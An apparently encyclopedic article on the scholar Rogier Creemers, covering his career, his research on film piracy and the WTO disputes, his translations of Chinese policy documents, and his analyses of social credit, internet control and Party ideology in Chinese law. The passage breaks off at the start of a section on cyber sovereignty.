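# Rogier Creemers: his career and his work on Chinese media law and digital governance

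## Training and career, from Leuven to Leiden

Rogier Creemers is a Belgian-born scholar of Chinese law and governance. He is an assistant professor in Modern Chinese Studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands, where he studies how China governs the internet, data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. He is known for this research and for his English translations of Chinese official documents, which he published on his website China Copyright and Media and later through DigiChina, which he co-founded as a joint project with Stanford University and the think tank New America.

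Creemers wrote his doctorate on film piracy in China before turning to the internet. He examined why illegal copies were so common and why neither Chinese law enforcement nor American trade pressure had got rid of them.

### How China makes rules

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government are joined in a Party-state, in which Party bodies direct state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms, is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission.

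A law in the strict sense comes from the national legislature, the National People's Congress, or from its Standing Committee. Regulations rank below laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the senior ones, and ministries and agencies write more detailed rules for their own fields. A policy document is an official plan, opinion, notice or white paper that sets aims and assigns tasks, usually without the force of law.

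Policy documents can still lead to changes faster than laws. Creemers (2012) described one case in *Marching In*, an article on China's trade in films and other cultural products. In October 2011 the Party's Central Committee issued a Decision on culture. The broadcasting regulator soon cut the number of entertainment shows on satellite channels and banned advertising inside television dramas. In December the State Council published a draft film law, which the legislature did not pass until 2016.

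### From Sinology to law

Creemers became curious about China through library books on its art, literature and history, he said in Oxford In China's December 2013 interview, *Dr Rogier Creemers*. He took a master's degree in Sinology, in his words "a rather classical course", at the University of Leuven. He turned to contemporary China later, when he went to study at Peking University in 2004. His Leiden University staff page, *Rogier Creemers*, lists an Academic China Exchange Scholarship for that year. Back in Leuven, he took a second master's, in international relations, because he wanted to understand China's place in the world.

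Jobs for someone with that profile were scarce, and for a while he taught Chinese, partly in adult classes. One of his students, a professor at Maastricht University, offered him a job at the law faculty as coordinator of the executive programme in Euro-Asian Law and Business Studies, with the chance to write a doctorate alongside it. His published biographies give no start date for the job, but he told Oxford In China that he spent three years on the doctoral research, which suggests he started in 2008 or 2009.

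In 2009 he also held a visiting doctoral scholarship at the China-EU School of Law in Beijing. His first publications appeared that year, including an article in Dutch, written with his supervisor, Anselm Kamperman Sanders, on the growing role of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in setting intellectual property standards. Maastricht awarded him the doctorate on 2 February 2012.

### The dissertation on film piracy

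In his thesis, *Explaining audiovisual media piracy in China* (2012), Creemers found two domestic causes for the illegal copying and sale of films and television programmes: the state allowed too few of them on to the legal market, and it was poorly organised to suppress the illegal market.

China severely limited the legal supply of foreign media. In 1994 the broadcasting regulator approved the import of 10 foreign films a year, and when China joined the WTO in 2001 it agreed to allow 20. Foreign media companies could enter only as minority partners in joint ventures, and only in certain less sensitive areas. Censors reviewed all imports. These restrictions were meant to keep foreign ideas out, but they also ensured demand for the pirated copies sold on the street.

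The restrictions cannot fully explain the piracy. Creemers himself noted that observers often described the Chinese film industry as another victim of piracy, and Chinese viewers could see its films legally. Price presumably explains some of that piracy. This is consistent with his thesis, in which he argued only that the restrictions *partly* encouraged piracy.

Piracy remained rampant in China even though few countries spent more per head on enforcing intellectual property rights, according to research by the political scientist Martin Dimitrov that Creemers cited. Creemers blamed the weak enforcement on structural problems in the public service, which kept the authorities from working together against piracy. Coordination was also poor in February 2012, when Xi Jinping, then vice-president, agreed with his American counterpart, Joe Biden, to let in more foreign films. A day later, the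 broadcasting regulator, which would have to carry out the agreement, told the *People's Daily* that nobody had yet informed it.

The most provocative claim in the thesis was that piracy is not "a bad thing", because it gives Chinese people access to information that they would otherwise be denied. This claim depends on the argument about supply, since piracy widens what people can see if a film is banned or not imported, but mostly saves them money if it is already in local cinemas. Even when viewers benefit, piracy may still have harmed filmmakers, including Chinese ones.

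### Two cases at the WTO

The United States had threatened China with trade sanctions over intellectual property three times since the early 1990s, and the two governments settled each time. In 2007 the United States instead brought two complaints to the WTO, which can rule on whether a member's laws break its trade commitments.

The first complaint, DS362, concerned copyright law and its enforcement, and it had three parts:

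- Article 4 of China's 2001 Copyright Law denied protection to works whose publication the state had prohibited. The United States argued that this broke the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty whose rules WTO law incorporates.
- Chinese prosecutors could bring criminal charges only above certain quantities of pirated goods. WTO law requires criminal penalties for wilful piracy "on a commercial scale", and the United States said that the Chinese thresholds were too high to meet that standard.
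- Chinese customs rules on the disposal of confiscated counterfeits were, in the American view, too lax.

The panel of trade experts ruled against China on Article 4 and, at least in part, on the disposal of goods. The claim about criminal thresholds, which mattered most for everyday piracy, failed. According to the American Society of International Law's note *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*, the panel read "commercial scale" as the usual size of commercial activity for a given product in a given market. The United States therefore needed evidence about actual Chinese markets, and the panel found that it had not provided enough. The WTO adopted the report on 20 March 2009, and both governments claimed to have won.

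China carried out the ruling quickly because it only had to rewrite a few provisions. The new Article 4 required copyright holders to exercise their rights lawfully and confirmed the state's power to censor. This changed little in practice for banned films. Their owners now had copyright in China but still could not legally sell copies there, so the demand for pirated ones remained.

Creemers took up the case in *The Effects of WTO Case DS362 on Audiovisual Media Piracy in China*, an eight-page article in the *European Intellectual Property Review* that Leiden University lists under 2009. The title indicates that he was interested in the consequences for piracy as well as the legal result. The distinction is useful because a government can comply fully with such a ruling without changing the street trade in pirated media.

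The second complaint, DS363, went much further, challenging the rules on who could import and distribute foreign films, publications, recordings and online music. Creemers (2009), in *Summary of and Comment on the Panel Report of Ds363*, observed that the United States had failed to establish a sizeable number of its claims because of its own lawyers' shortcomings, and that none of the claims dealt with Chinese restrictions on content. The United States won most of its other claims and largely kept its victory on appeal. China then made changes that Creemers later called cosmetic.

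The February 2012 agreement between Biden and Xi was a substitute for fuller compliance with the WTO ruling. It allowed 14 additional films a year, with a preference for those available in 3D or IMAX, and raised the foreign studio's share of ticket revenue from 13 to 25 percent. Foreign films were still limited to a third of total screen time. Creemers also corrected an error common in the Chinese and Western press, which had reported that the ruling required China to drop its quota of 20 films. The quota was part of the terms on which China had joined the WTO, so the ruling did not affect it.

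In *Marching In*, Creemers compared the statements of the American and Chinese governments to explain why so much legal pressure had achieved so little. He concluded that they were talking past each other. The Americans spoke about rules and lost sales, while Chinese officials spoke about damage to relations and defended their right to censor, which neither case had challenged. Hollywood wanted an open market, but the Chinese leadership regarded films as political tools that it had to control. Creemers also saw little will in Washington to force the issue during an economic crisis, when the United States needed China's help on other matters.

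Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, and Creemers wrote that nobody should take official discourse at face value. He also warned against judging China's whole record at the WTO by one very sensitive sector. But later complaints from the American industry support him on the narrower point. In its *Comments on China's WTO Compliance* (2021), the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of US copyright trade associations, still called China's implementation of the 2009 rulings inadequate. In a January 2026 submission, IIPA (2026) added that restrictions on market access were making piracy worse. The alliance lobbies for access and so has an interest in making this argument, but it has no sympathy for piracy and still describes the mechanism much as Creemers did.

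### Oxford and the turn to the internet

Creemers was at Oxford by March 2012, when *Marching In* listed him as a researcher at the university's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy (PCMLP). No published source gives the date of his arrival. He received a Rubicon scholarship, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awards to young researchers, in 2013, so he cannot have first come to Oxford on it.

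The programme combined research with practical exchange. According to PCMLP's *Chinese Media Law*, the programme held an annual media law moot court with Renmin University in Beijing, often alongside other events, including an internet law conference with Stanford and Peking universities. The European Union funded workshops and training for judges. Creemers travelled to China regularly for the EU project and edited OxOn China, a blog that presented academic work on China to a wider readership.

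Creemers told Oxford In China that too few legal scholars combined a solid grounding in law with deep knowledge of Chinese legal history and culture, and that many studies judged Chinese reforms by "superficial axioms" about how the society worked. He preferred what the Australian scholar Geremie Barmé calls New Sinology, the study of contemporary China through its language, history, and classical and modern culture. His own subject had by then grown from film piracy into communications law in the broadest sense, meaning how the state governs the production and spread of ideas.

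Seen that way, his work on the internet continued his piracy research. He explained that before the internet, the authorities kept control by dividing the media by region and sector and granting privileges. Whether a message could appear depended on its author, audience and channel. Pirated discs had bypassed one part of that system, and the internet bypassed far more of it because individuals could now reach a large public without a licence or prior permission.

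In a 2013 interview, the year before the CAC took its present form, Creemers said that foreign observers made too much of the political opinions people could now post, which the government could ignore. He thought it mattered more that propaganda officials had lost control over the publication of *facts* about corruption, pollution and unsafe food. He gave no supporting data for these views.

Creemers also carried two other questions from his work on piracy into his work on the internet. The first was whether a large and divided administration could carry out its own policies, which he took up in a 2015 article, *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance*. The second was how much say outsiders should have, which had earlier come up in a dispute over films at the WTO. It came up again in the dispute over cyber sovereignty, the Chinese government's position that each state may govern the internet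 within its borders without outside interference. In 2016 he published a chapter on cultural products and the WTO and an essay on the cyber sovereignty agenda. Film and copyright do not appear in the titles of his academic work after that year.

### Leiden

Nor does any published source give a date for his move to Leiden. The earliest trace is a grant from 2016. By June 2018 he was a researcher at the Van Vollenhoven Institute, which belongs to Leiden's law school, and he now works in the Faculty of Humanities, at the Leiden Institute for Area Studies. Leiden University lists three grants from his first years there:

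- **2016:** a project grant from the Leiden Asia Centre, a research centre on contemporary Asia. The list gives no purpose for it.
- **2017:** a Vidi grant from NWO for "The Smart State: Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and the Law in China". As Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers receives VIDI grant* (2018) announced, it was worth 800,000 euros and would pay for research, with two doctoral students, on how technology in courts and administration changes the relationship between citizens and the state.
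- **2017:** a project grant from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry also funded his Leiden Asia Centre project on China's influence on the diplomacy and technical governance of cyberspace, and this grant is probably the source of that money.

The staff page still presents the Vidi and cybersecurity projects as current, but Leiden Asia Centre's *Rogier Creemers* gives the cybersecurity project's dates as 2019 to 2023. The funded work on the Vidi project has probably finished too. Both institutions still call Creemers its principal investigator and neither gives an end date, but Vidi grants normally run for five years, and he and two colleagues published a book, *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, in 2023.

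Leiden's English pages use both "lecturer" and "assistant professor" for Creemers's post, which has a single title, *universitair docent*, in Leiden University's Dutch-language *Rogier Creemers*. He is also an affiliate of the Lau China Institute at King's College London. In Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers*, a staff profile from 2022, he described dividing his time between teaching, academic papers, conferences and briefings at the foreign ministry. By then he had not been able to travel to China since 2019. Leiden University's *Browsing Chinese policy documents with AI* (2023) reported that NWO had awarded him another grant that year, this time to screen Chinese policy documents with digital techniques.

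## Translating and reading official Chinese documents

### China Copyright and Media

During his doctoral research, Creemers began translating Chinese laws and policy documents and putting them online. His website, China Copyright and Media, grew into a database on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology. He did most of the translations himself, and other scholars and observers contributed some. According to DigiChina, which later took over part of the collection, the Communist Party can be opaque but leaves a great deal of source material for analysts who have time to work through it. DigiChina says Creemers wanted to save them some of that time by providing translations for free.

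One of Creemers's early translations follows on from his work on the WTO. In March 2012 the National Copyright Administration released a draft revision of the Copyright Law, and his translation now appears on DigiChina as *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China (Revision Draft)* (2012). Under Article 5 of the draft, copyright holders may not break the law or harm the public interest in exercising their rights, and the state supervises the circulation of works. China had adopted much the same rule after losing the WTO copyright case. Anyone following the dispute could now check in English that the drafters did not plan to give up censorship.

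According to DigiChina, a project that Creemers co-founded, over 800 academic papers have cited China Copyright and Media, and tens of thousands of people still visit it each year. These figures measure use rather than accuracy, and with so many readers, a translation error can spread widely.

### DigiChina

DigiChina began in 2017. New America published its early work, and Stanford University now hosts its website. DigiChina publishes translations and analysis on subjects such as algorithms, semiconductors, cross-border data transfers and China's digital currency.

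Translation became a group effort at DigiChina. Creemers's co-authors have included Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina; Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, both analysts of Chinese technology policy; Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military's use of technology; Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Webster, Creemers, Kania and Triolo translated the State Council's AI development plan in 2017. It is unclear whether DigiChina was still publishing in 2026.

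Creemers no longer adds to China Copyright and Media. It stays online as an archive, partly because much of its content is unrelated to the internet and DigiChina does not plan to reproduce it. The translations that DigiChina did import came from a website that was largely one man's work, and they carry a warning that DigiChina has not edited, double-checked or standardised them. DigiChina is correcting them gradually and notes each change.

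### The 2014 plan for social credit

One text with this warning is Creemers's translation of a plan for the social credit system, a set of Chinese programmes that record whether people and firms meet legal and financial obligations, and reward or punish them accordingly. The State Council issued the plan on 14 June 2014, with a 2020 deadline. DigiChina's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) has Creemers's English version above the Chinese original.

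The plan covers government, commerce, society and the courts. Much of it is about businesses and professions, from coal mines and drug makers to accountants. Only a few paragraphs deal with ordinary people. In one, the State Council ordered officials to use the national population database to create credit records for everyone in the country, and to give special attention to certain occupations, including lawyers, teachers, tourist guides and vets.

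Under the plan's paragraph on the internet, officials were to evaluate people's online behaviour, record their credit rank, and blacklist those who committed online fraud or spread rumours. Elsewhere in the plan, agencies and regions were to share information and punish offenders jointly, so that "those breaking trust meet with difficulty at every step".

The text includes universal records, ranks for online conduct and penalties that carry over from one agency to the next, but the State Council did not propose to combine them into a single score for each citizen. Readers understandably inferred such a score from these lines.

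Creemers's translation contains two slips that bear on this question. In his English, officials must set up records for the listed occupations "and record their credit ranking", but the Chinese sentence mentions only records, so the addition makes the plan look more like a scoring scheme than it was. He also left out a sentence in the paragraph on e-commerce, in which the State Council called for the exchange of e-commerce credit information with related information from other areas of society. That sentence would have supported the fear that shopping data might end up in government files, although the translation keeps a similar line about online credit information in the paragraph on the internet. Neither slip changes the general sense of the plan, but a second translator would probably have caught both.

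### How Creemers read the system

In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, a report for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, Creemers (2020) rejected the popular picture of a computer that watched everything people did and gave each of them a score. He called it "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail". He quoted a version of it from Samantha Power, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, who had told a Harvard audience that China was using AI to process every citizen's movements, purchases, social media posts and religion into a continually updated score.

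He started with the history of social credit, having translated much of the source material himself. In the early 2000s Chinese leaders worried that fraud, counterfeiting and unpaid debts would hold back the economy. The State Council's first guidelines on social credit, from 2007, were mainly economic. The Party broadened the project to social morality in October 2011, in the same Decision on culture that preceded the cuts to television entertainment. Two years later the Supreme People's Court issued rules for publishing the names of people who had not complied with judgments against them.

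Cities had begun their own schemes before the 2014 plan. Hangzhou set one up in 2002, with 69 government departments. Creemers therefore read the plan as an attempt to bring order to many existing local projects rather than a design for a single system.

The system officials then built had two main parts. One was a national database of records that government bodies already held, such as tax payments, licences and court judgments. An official catalogue from 2016 listed around 400 types of information, about 80 percent of which concerned businesses. Some of the detail was petty, such as the Ministry of Culture's information on late returns of library books.

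The other part was a set of blacklists, each run by the agency responsible for the field. The Supreme People's Court ran the broadest, which covered people and firms that evaded court verdicts, and more than 40 other agencies helped by supplying information or imposing penalties. People on this list could not fly, take high-speed trains or stay in expensive hotels, and they had trouble getting loans. They were listed only after a court or agency had ruled against them, and they could get off the list by putting the matter right. According to Creemers, AI made none of these decisions, and the government did not score individuals at national level.

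Creemers traced part of the confusion to Sesame Credit, a private rating from Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Foreign journalists often mistook it for part of the government system. Sesame Credit used machine learning to give customers a score between 350 and 950, based partly on how much they spent and whether their friends had high scores. A high score brought perks such as easier loans and waived deposits.

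Some local governments did score people. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, each resident started with 1,000 points, and the official catalogue listed 150 ways to gain points and 570 ways to lose them. Residents lost 10 points for abusing their dog and 100 for burying someone in an oversized grave.

These local schemes complicate one of Creemers's main claims, that social credit only strengthens the enforcement of existing rules and cannot create new offences. The claim fits the court blacklist well, but fits less well with plans in Zhejiang province, which he also reported, to punish "malicious, frequent job-hoppers" who had broken no law. He expected a national Social Credit Law to stop such overreach. He also expected a public draft by early 2021, but the government did not publish one until November 2022.

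Creemers warned that centralisation, together with the growth of surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic, was increasing the state's capacity for intrusive control. But he considered the risk of automated, AI-driven repression through social credit low, because he thought the Party would never let an algorithm make its officials' decisions. That is a judgement about the Party's motives, which the documents on social credit can support only indirectly.

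### The MERICS study

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, studied the same subject a few months later. For *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee collected 1,456 national and provincial documents and around 1,000 from cities. They also compiled data on 28 cities that the government had chosen as models, which let them compare the plans with some of the results.

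They agreed with Creemers on the central point that there was no unified score. The original plan had not included one. Private technology companies had no part in the official system, which ran largely on human decisions and sometimes on Excel sheets. In the 28 model cities, just over 700,000 people and companies were on blacklists, equal to about 0.5 percent of the combined population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings concerned people who could afford to repay a loan or pay a court-ordered fine but refused to.

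Creemers thought the government had broadly met the plan's targets for 2020, though he called data-sharing between agencies "spotty". But MERICS judged the work behind schedule and found that the government had missed one of the plan's central goals, a working system for sharing information. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various sectoral blacklists reached the central databases.

Accounts of local scoring also differ. Creemers based his description of Zhejiang's scheme on the province's own scorecard, under which people with low scores could lose benefits or be ineligible for public jobs. In the cities that MERICS examined, taking part was voluntary and people with low scores missed out only on minor rewards. Only about 5 percent of people in Xiamen and about 15 percent in Hangzhou had activated an account. The scorecard is good evidence of what officials in Zhejiang were planning,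 but not of how many people such a scheme would affect.

MERICS also paid more attention to abuse. A system that enforces all laws also enforces censorship laws. In Inner Mongolia, the authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had introduced a mandatory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. These cases do not support the claim that there is a single score, but they suggest that tying punishments to existing law protects people less than Creemers's summary implies.

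### Are Party documents propaganda?

In a 2023 interview with Leiden University, Creemers argued that official Chinese documents can help outsiders understand Chinese policy. He reasoned that a party with 95 million members has to tell its own people what to do, and that it writes white papers, reports and local regulations for that purpose. Many people suspect that Party documents are propaganda and not worth reading, and Creemers accepted that this may be true of texts written for foreigners.

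The State Council addressed the 2014 plan to provincial governments and ministries. It ordered them to form working groups, set aside money and report on progress, and said that officials who did too little would be held accountable. It also conceded that fraud, tax evasion and the sale of counterfeits continued "in spite of repeated bans", an admission that would be unlikely in a document written as publicity.

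Still, his reply has limits. The Party has to inform its officials, but it can circulate sensitive instructions internally without publishing them. The documents it does publish are evidence of what leaders wanted, but local officials may do something else or nothing at all. Suzhou, for instance, planned to work with gaming platforms to penalise video gamers through its "Osmanthus" score, but MERICS found that this never happened.

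To find out what happened locally, researchers need evidence beyond official documents, such as local data, interviews and visits. Creemers relied on documents partly because such evidence was hard to get. Travel restrictions and political pressure had made research inside China much harder, and some online databases had closed to foreign users.

### Reading documents in bulk

In 2023, NWO awarded Creemers a grant for a project called Reading China Better. NWO funded 60 of the 180 applications in that round, according to Leiden University's *NWO Open Competition grants for six researchers* (2023), and applicants could ask for up to 400,000 euros. Creemers proposed to develop tools for processing large numbers of official and semi-official sources and spotting trends in them. In the interview with Leiden University, he described the project mainly as a service to other researchers. He also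 hoped it would help Dutch officials, who often looked at one Chinese law without seeing how it fitted into the larger picture.

Brussee, the co-author of the MERICS study, joined Creemers at Leiden that year as a doctoral candidate. He has his own NWO grant, according to Leiden University's *Vincent Brussee*, and LeidenAsiaCentre's *Vincent Brussee* lists him as the founder of the Reading China Better database. Creemers and Brussee presented their methods together in March 2024. Leiden University's announcement, *Digital Humanities for Contemporary Policy Research* (2024), said they were collecting hundreds of thousands of documents and using language-processing software to study government transparency and the effects of public consultation on internet policy. They also faced blocked websites, poor data and security risks.

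Brussee has since published results on both subjects. For the work on transparency, he gathered around 310,000 documents from more than 80 official websites between 2021 and 2023. Chinese agencies number many of their documents in sequence, so he could detect missing ones from gaps in the numbering. If numbers 5 and 7 are public, for example, there must also be a number 6. To account for documents issued after the last known number, he estimated the total with a statistical method that the Allies used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers.

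He found that the State Council had published 88 percent of its highest-ranking documents in 2018 but only 54.5 percent in 2022. Disclosure rose over the years in fields close to daily life, such as education and the environment, but fell in science and technology, where Creemers does much of his own work. The government did not publish its 2021 to 2025 five-year plan for science and technology.

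Published documents can also vanish. In 2023, Brussee checked a sample of links from 2021 and found that about a fifth no longer worked. Most had failed for technical reasons, and officials had deliberately removed only about 2 percent of the documents. The housing ministry, for example, lost some of the first local plans for social credit when it rebuilt its website. Independent archives such as China Copyright and Media are useful for this reason too.

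In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, Brussee (2026) compared the CAC's draft rules with the final versions. He began with the strict draft rules for generative AI that the CAC published in April 2023. DigiChina asked ten specialists to comment on the draft, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major rewrite. But 64 days after the comment period closed, the CAC surprised them by issuing a much looser version, which exempted research and development and any system not offered to the public.

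Brussee then used language-processing software to look for patterns across the CAC's other rules. He concluded that the changes depended more on the bureaucracy's complexity and policy preferences than on pressure from society. His method can measure how far a text changed, but it cannot show the discussions inside the CAC that led to the change. Neither study follows a national technology policy down to the local level, which Creemers had told Leiden University he would eventually like to do.

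## Legal and institutional studies of the Party, the internet and data

### Internet control under Xi Jinping

Before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, many agencies regulated the Chinese internet. The telecommunications ministry wanted to get people online, the police wanted to watch them, and propaganda officials treated websites as publishers. Creemers (2015), in *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance*, described how these agencies obstructed each other. For example, a dispute between the press regulator and the Ministry of Culture over who could license online games took the country's most popular game, World of Warcraft, offline for months. MERICS also described regulation in this period as hampered by the number of agencies involved.

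Social media exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Propaganda officials knew how to supervise licensed newspapers and broadcasters but had not expected ordinary users to produce news. After a train crash near Wenzhou in 2011, distress messages and photographs from the scene spread on Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, before censors could respond. Some Weibo celebrities, known as "Big Vs", had tens of millions of followers.

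The government had set up a State Internet Information Office that year but had given it no staff of its own. Xi's administration gave it staff and, in 2013, a forceful director, Lu Wei. In February 2014 Xi became chair of a new Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatisation. "Informatisation" is the official term for bringing information technology into all areas of the economy and government. The premier, the central bank governor and the ministers responsible for finance and the police sat on the group. Lu's office ran its daily business and took a new English name, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In August the State Council put the office in charge of all online content.

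According to Creemers, the leadership wanted to make online discussion less public, bring internet policy under central control, and prepare for much wider use of technology in government. It made quick progress on the first aim. In August 2013 Lu gathered online celebrities on state television and set seven "baselines" for their conduct, including respect for the socialist system. Police then arrested Charles Xue, a businessman with 12 million followers, officially for soliciting prostitutes. In September the country's highest court and prosecutor's office announced that people could go to prison for up to three years if 500 users reposted their false information or 5,000 viewed it. Many users moved to WeChat, a messaging app that then limited groups to 100 members.

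Creemers had good evidence for the changes in the rules, since most of the documents were public, but less for their effects. He cited official reports that public opinion had moved closer to the Party's line and judged their optimism "not wholly undeserved", though he acknowledged a lack of independent research. The fall in Weibo use shows that people left a public platform, but they may have kept their opinions and shared them elsewhere.

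He also drew on interviews in Beijing to study central control, and these revealed disagreements among officials. A policymaker told him that the government had not yet published its national cyber strategy partly because officials could not agree whether growth or security should come first. Lines of authority were also unclear. Lu reported directly to Xi, but as a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department he also reported to its chief. The CAC and the foreign ministry sent separate delegations to a conference on cyberspace in The Hague. Creemers expected such problems to continue. According to The China Story's *Nailing Jello to a Wall*, Lu left the CAC suddenly in June 2016, and the Chinese media gave no explanation. The agency gained new powers after he left, so its rise did not depend only on one ambitious director.

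### Making society legible

In *Cyber China*, Creemers (2016) examined the purpose of China's internet controls. He drew on the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society to make it "legible", or easy to read and govern. Real-name registration made internet users more legible by making it easier to connect posts, purchases and locations to a particular person. By January 2015, more than 80 percent of WeChat users had reportedly registered under their real identities. The authorities also wanted to make it harder for citizens to see what others were saying. WeChat suited them better than Weibo because information spread more slowly there, while the police could reportedly still monitor conversations.

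Scholars had often compared China's internet to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one hidden watchman can observe every inmate. Creemers thought a better comparison was becoming the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's "Panspectron", in which many sensors collect information about everyone at once and computers then select what is relevant.

The Party also monitored its own officials. In January 2015 its anti-corruption body launched an app that let citizens report corrupt officials directly to Beijing. Weibo users had been exposing such officials in public. With the app, the central leadership could still learn about local abuses, but could decide whether to make them public.

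This led Creemers to challenge a popular explanation for the Party's survival. Steve Tsang had described China's system as "consultative Leninism", and He Baogang and Mark Warren had written about its growing use of public deliberation. Creemers replied that Xi's administration had closed many of the channels through which people could raise issues on their own initiative. Officials still invited comments on draft rules, as the CAC later did for generative AI, but the Party can ask for advice on technical questions without allowing open political debate.

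Some of Creemers's expectations about surveillance have held up less well. Based on the 2014 plan for the social credit system, he predicted that the system would extend the logic of the *dang'an*, the personal file that Chinese authorities keep, to "every connected member of society", and that penalties could include joblessness. By 2020, he was correcting other people's exaggerated accounts of the system.

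He also wrote that surveillance was moving from neighbourhood informers to cameras and algorithms. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, instead described digital technology merging with grassroots organisations. If surveillance still relies on local people to watch their neighbours, their mistakes, favouritism and reluctance affect how well it works.

### Cyber-Leninism

Creemers was already discussing "cyber Leninism" while at Oxford, in a podcast for The China Project. The term refers to a Leninist party's use of digital technology to obtain the discipline and obedience it has long wanted. Such a party claims to understand the direction of history, and therefore claims the right to lead society and demand unity from its members.

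In *Cyber-Leninism*, Creemers (2017) asked how China had changed the internet, whereas many earlier researchers had asked how the internet would change China. He began with imperial rule, because he thought Leninism had succeeded in China partly by fitting older Confucian ideas. In both traditions, only people who have mastered the correct doctrine are fit to govern, and all legitimate interests can ultimately be reconciled, so disagreement looks like a mistake or disobedience. But a Confucian official could criticise the emperor by appealing to Heaven, whereas the Party recognises no authority above itself.

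Creemers compared Leninism to emergency surgery because it can mobilise a country in a crisis but is poorly suited to a prosperous society whose members want different things. To keep its sense of purpose, the Party needs "an enemy to fight against and a mission to struggle for". This can be self-defeating, since treating minor complaints as political threats may antagonise people who would otherwise have stayed peaceful.

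Imperial officials had to persuade people to obey, but technology seemed to offer the Party a way to avoid this. Creemers writes that "technology makes consent superfluous", because a government that controls the computer code can steer people towards compliance or make unwanted actions impossible.

That claim goes too far. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes police visits and arrests alongside digital surveillance, which suggests that technology has not replaced older forms of coercion. The leadership also still cares what people think. When a collection of Xi's speeches about the internet came out, Zhou, Feng and Hu reported in *With rising confidence, Xi Jinping wields the internet as a tool* that he had worried about losing the battle for public opinion online. This supports Creemers's account of the leadership's fears, but a leader who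 worries about public opinion still wants consent.

The cultural part of the argument is harder to test. Creemers saw a cycle going back to the Party's wartime base at Yan'an in the 1940s, in which leaders allowed criticism, intellectuals voiced it, and a crackdown followed. He thought this cycle was repeating more slowly on the internet. But a government that simply wanted to stay in power might have behaved in much the same way. Creemers accepted that the desire to stay in power could be a valid explanation in general terms, but argued that it left out how the Party understood its own right to rule. He also denied that China was unique.

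### Law as a tool of Party rule

In the 1990s and 2000s, many scholars expected Chinese law to become more like the law of liberal democracies. In 2002, Randall Peerenboom more cautiously predicted that China would develop a "thin" rule of law, with consistent procedures but without liberal political values.

In *Party Ideology and Chinese Law* (2020), Creemers argued that even this was unlikely, because the Party would not bind itself to follow legal procedure in every field. He reconstructed its reasoning from its constitution, speeches and resolutions. The Party believes that history moves through stages, each with a "principal contradiction", a central problem that the Party must identify and solve. For Mao this was class struggle, and for Deng Xiaoping it was economic backwardness. In 2017 Xi changed it again, to put more emphasis on balanced and equitable development. In this view,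 law has to serve the current task, so it must change when the task does. In 1982 the Party's legal reformer Peng Zhen compared reality to a mother and law to her child.

On this view, law gives the state power and directs how officials use it, whereas under the liberal idea of the rule of law it also limits what the state may do. Chinese citizens can challenge some official decisions in court. Creemers thought that these lawsuits, though they look like a limit on state power, mainly helped central leaders to discipline lower-level officials and prevent unrest, and that justice for the citizen was a side benefit. He likewise read Xi's statement that power must be in a "cage" of rules as a warning to individual officials.

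Chinese courts cannot overturn laws or State Council regulations. The Supreme People's Court once based a ruling on the Constitution, in the Qi Yuling case, but the leadership soon began to curb legal activism and the court withdrew the ruling. Creemers therefore described constitutional rights such as free speech as conditional privileges.

Ideology is less evident in commercial and family law than in the trial of a dissident or a disgraced senior official, and Creemers did not claim that the Party interferes everywhere. Flora Sapio had written about "zones of lawlessness" in criminal justice, where the authorities suspend the normal rules. Creemers suggested that similar zones exist in all areas of law and that the unevenness is intentional.

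This is the most debatable step in his argument. Peerenboom had blamed the system's failings on incomplete legislation, weak courts and corruption, which would also produce uneven results. In his own thesis, Creemers had attributed poor copyright enforcement to disorganisation rather than design. Party documents can show that leaders wanted to be free to override the law. Researchers would need court files and interviews with judges and officials to find out whether leaders did so in a particular case or the court was merely weak or corrupt. Creemers conceded that nobody could predict specific rules or judgments from ideology alone.

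Another common objection is that few officials still believe in socialism. Creemers answered that belief matters less than it seems, since a judge can apply a rule without thinking it the best one. Ideology also determines which proposals people can safely make. In 2013, for example, reformers failed to win official acceptance for "constitutional governance", which came to signal dissent. The Party later adopted "governing the country according to the Constitution", which sounds almost the same in English but came to signal loyalty.

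The chapter appeared in *Law and the Party in China*, which Creemers edited with Susan Trevaskes, a professor of Chinese studies at Griffith University in Australia. In their introduction, *Ideology and Organisation in Chinese Law* (2020), they explained that the book was mainly about how leaders design the legal system and less about how it works in practice. Chalmers Johnson had accused earlier scholars who took this approach of mistaking myth for reality. The editors accepted the criticism for research on people's daily conduct, but argued that understanding the purpose of legal reforms also required studying the myth.

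Their best example was a 2014 Party decision on the rule of law. The Central Committee called for more professional judges and tighter limits on the police, but also asserted the Party's authority over the whole legal process. These aims conflict if law is meant to restrain the Party, but not if it is meant to make officials reliably carry out the Party's wishes.

Even that purpose may have been losing importance. In *Disorientation for the New Era*, a chapter in the same book, Seppänen (2020) observed that Party leaders seemed to want less governance by law and more openly political supervision of discipline.

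### Cyber sovereignty

Chinese diplomats have promoted cyber sovereignty since at least 2010, but official definitions are vague. Creemers (2020), in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, found three principles in them:

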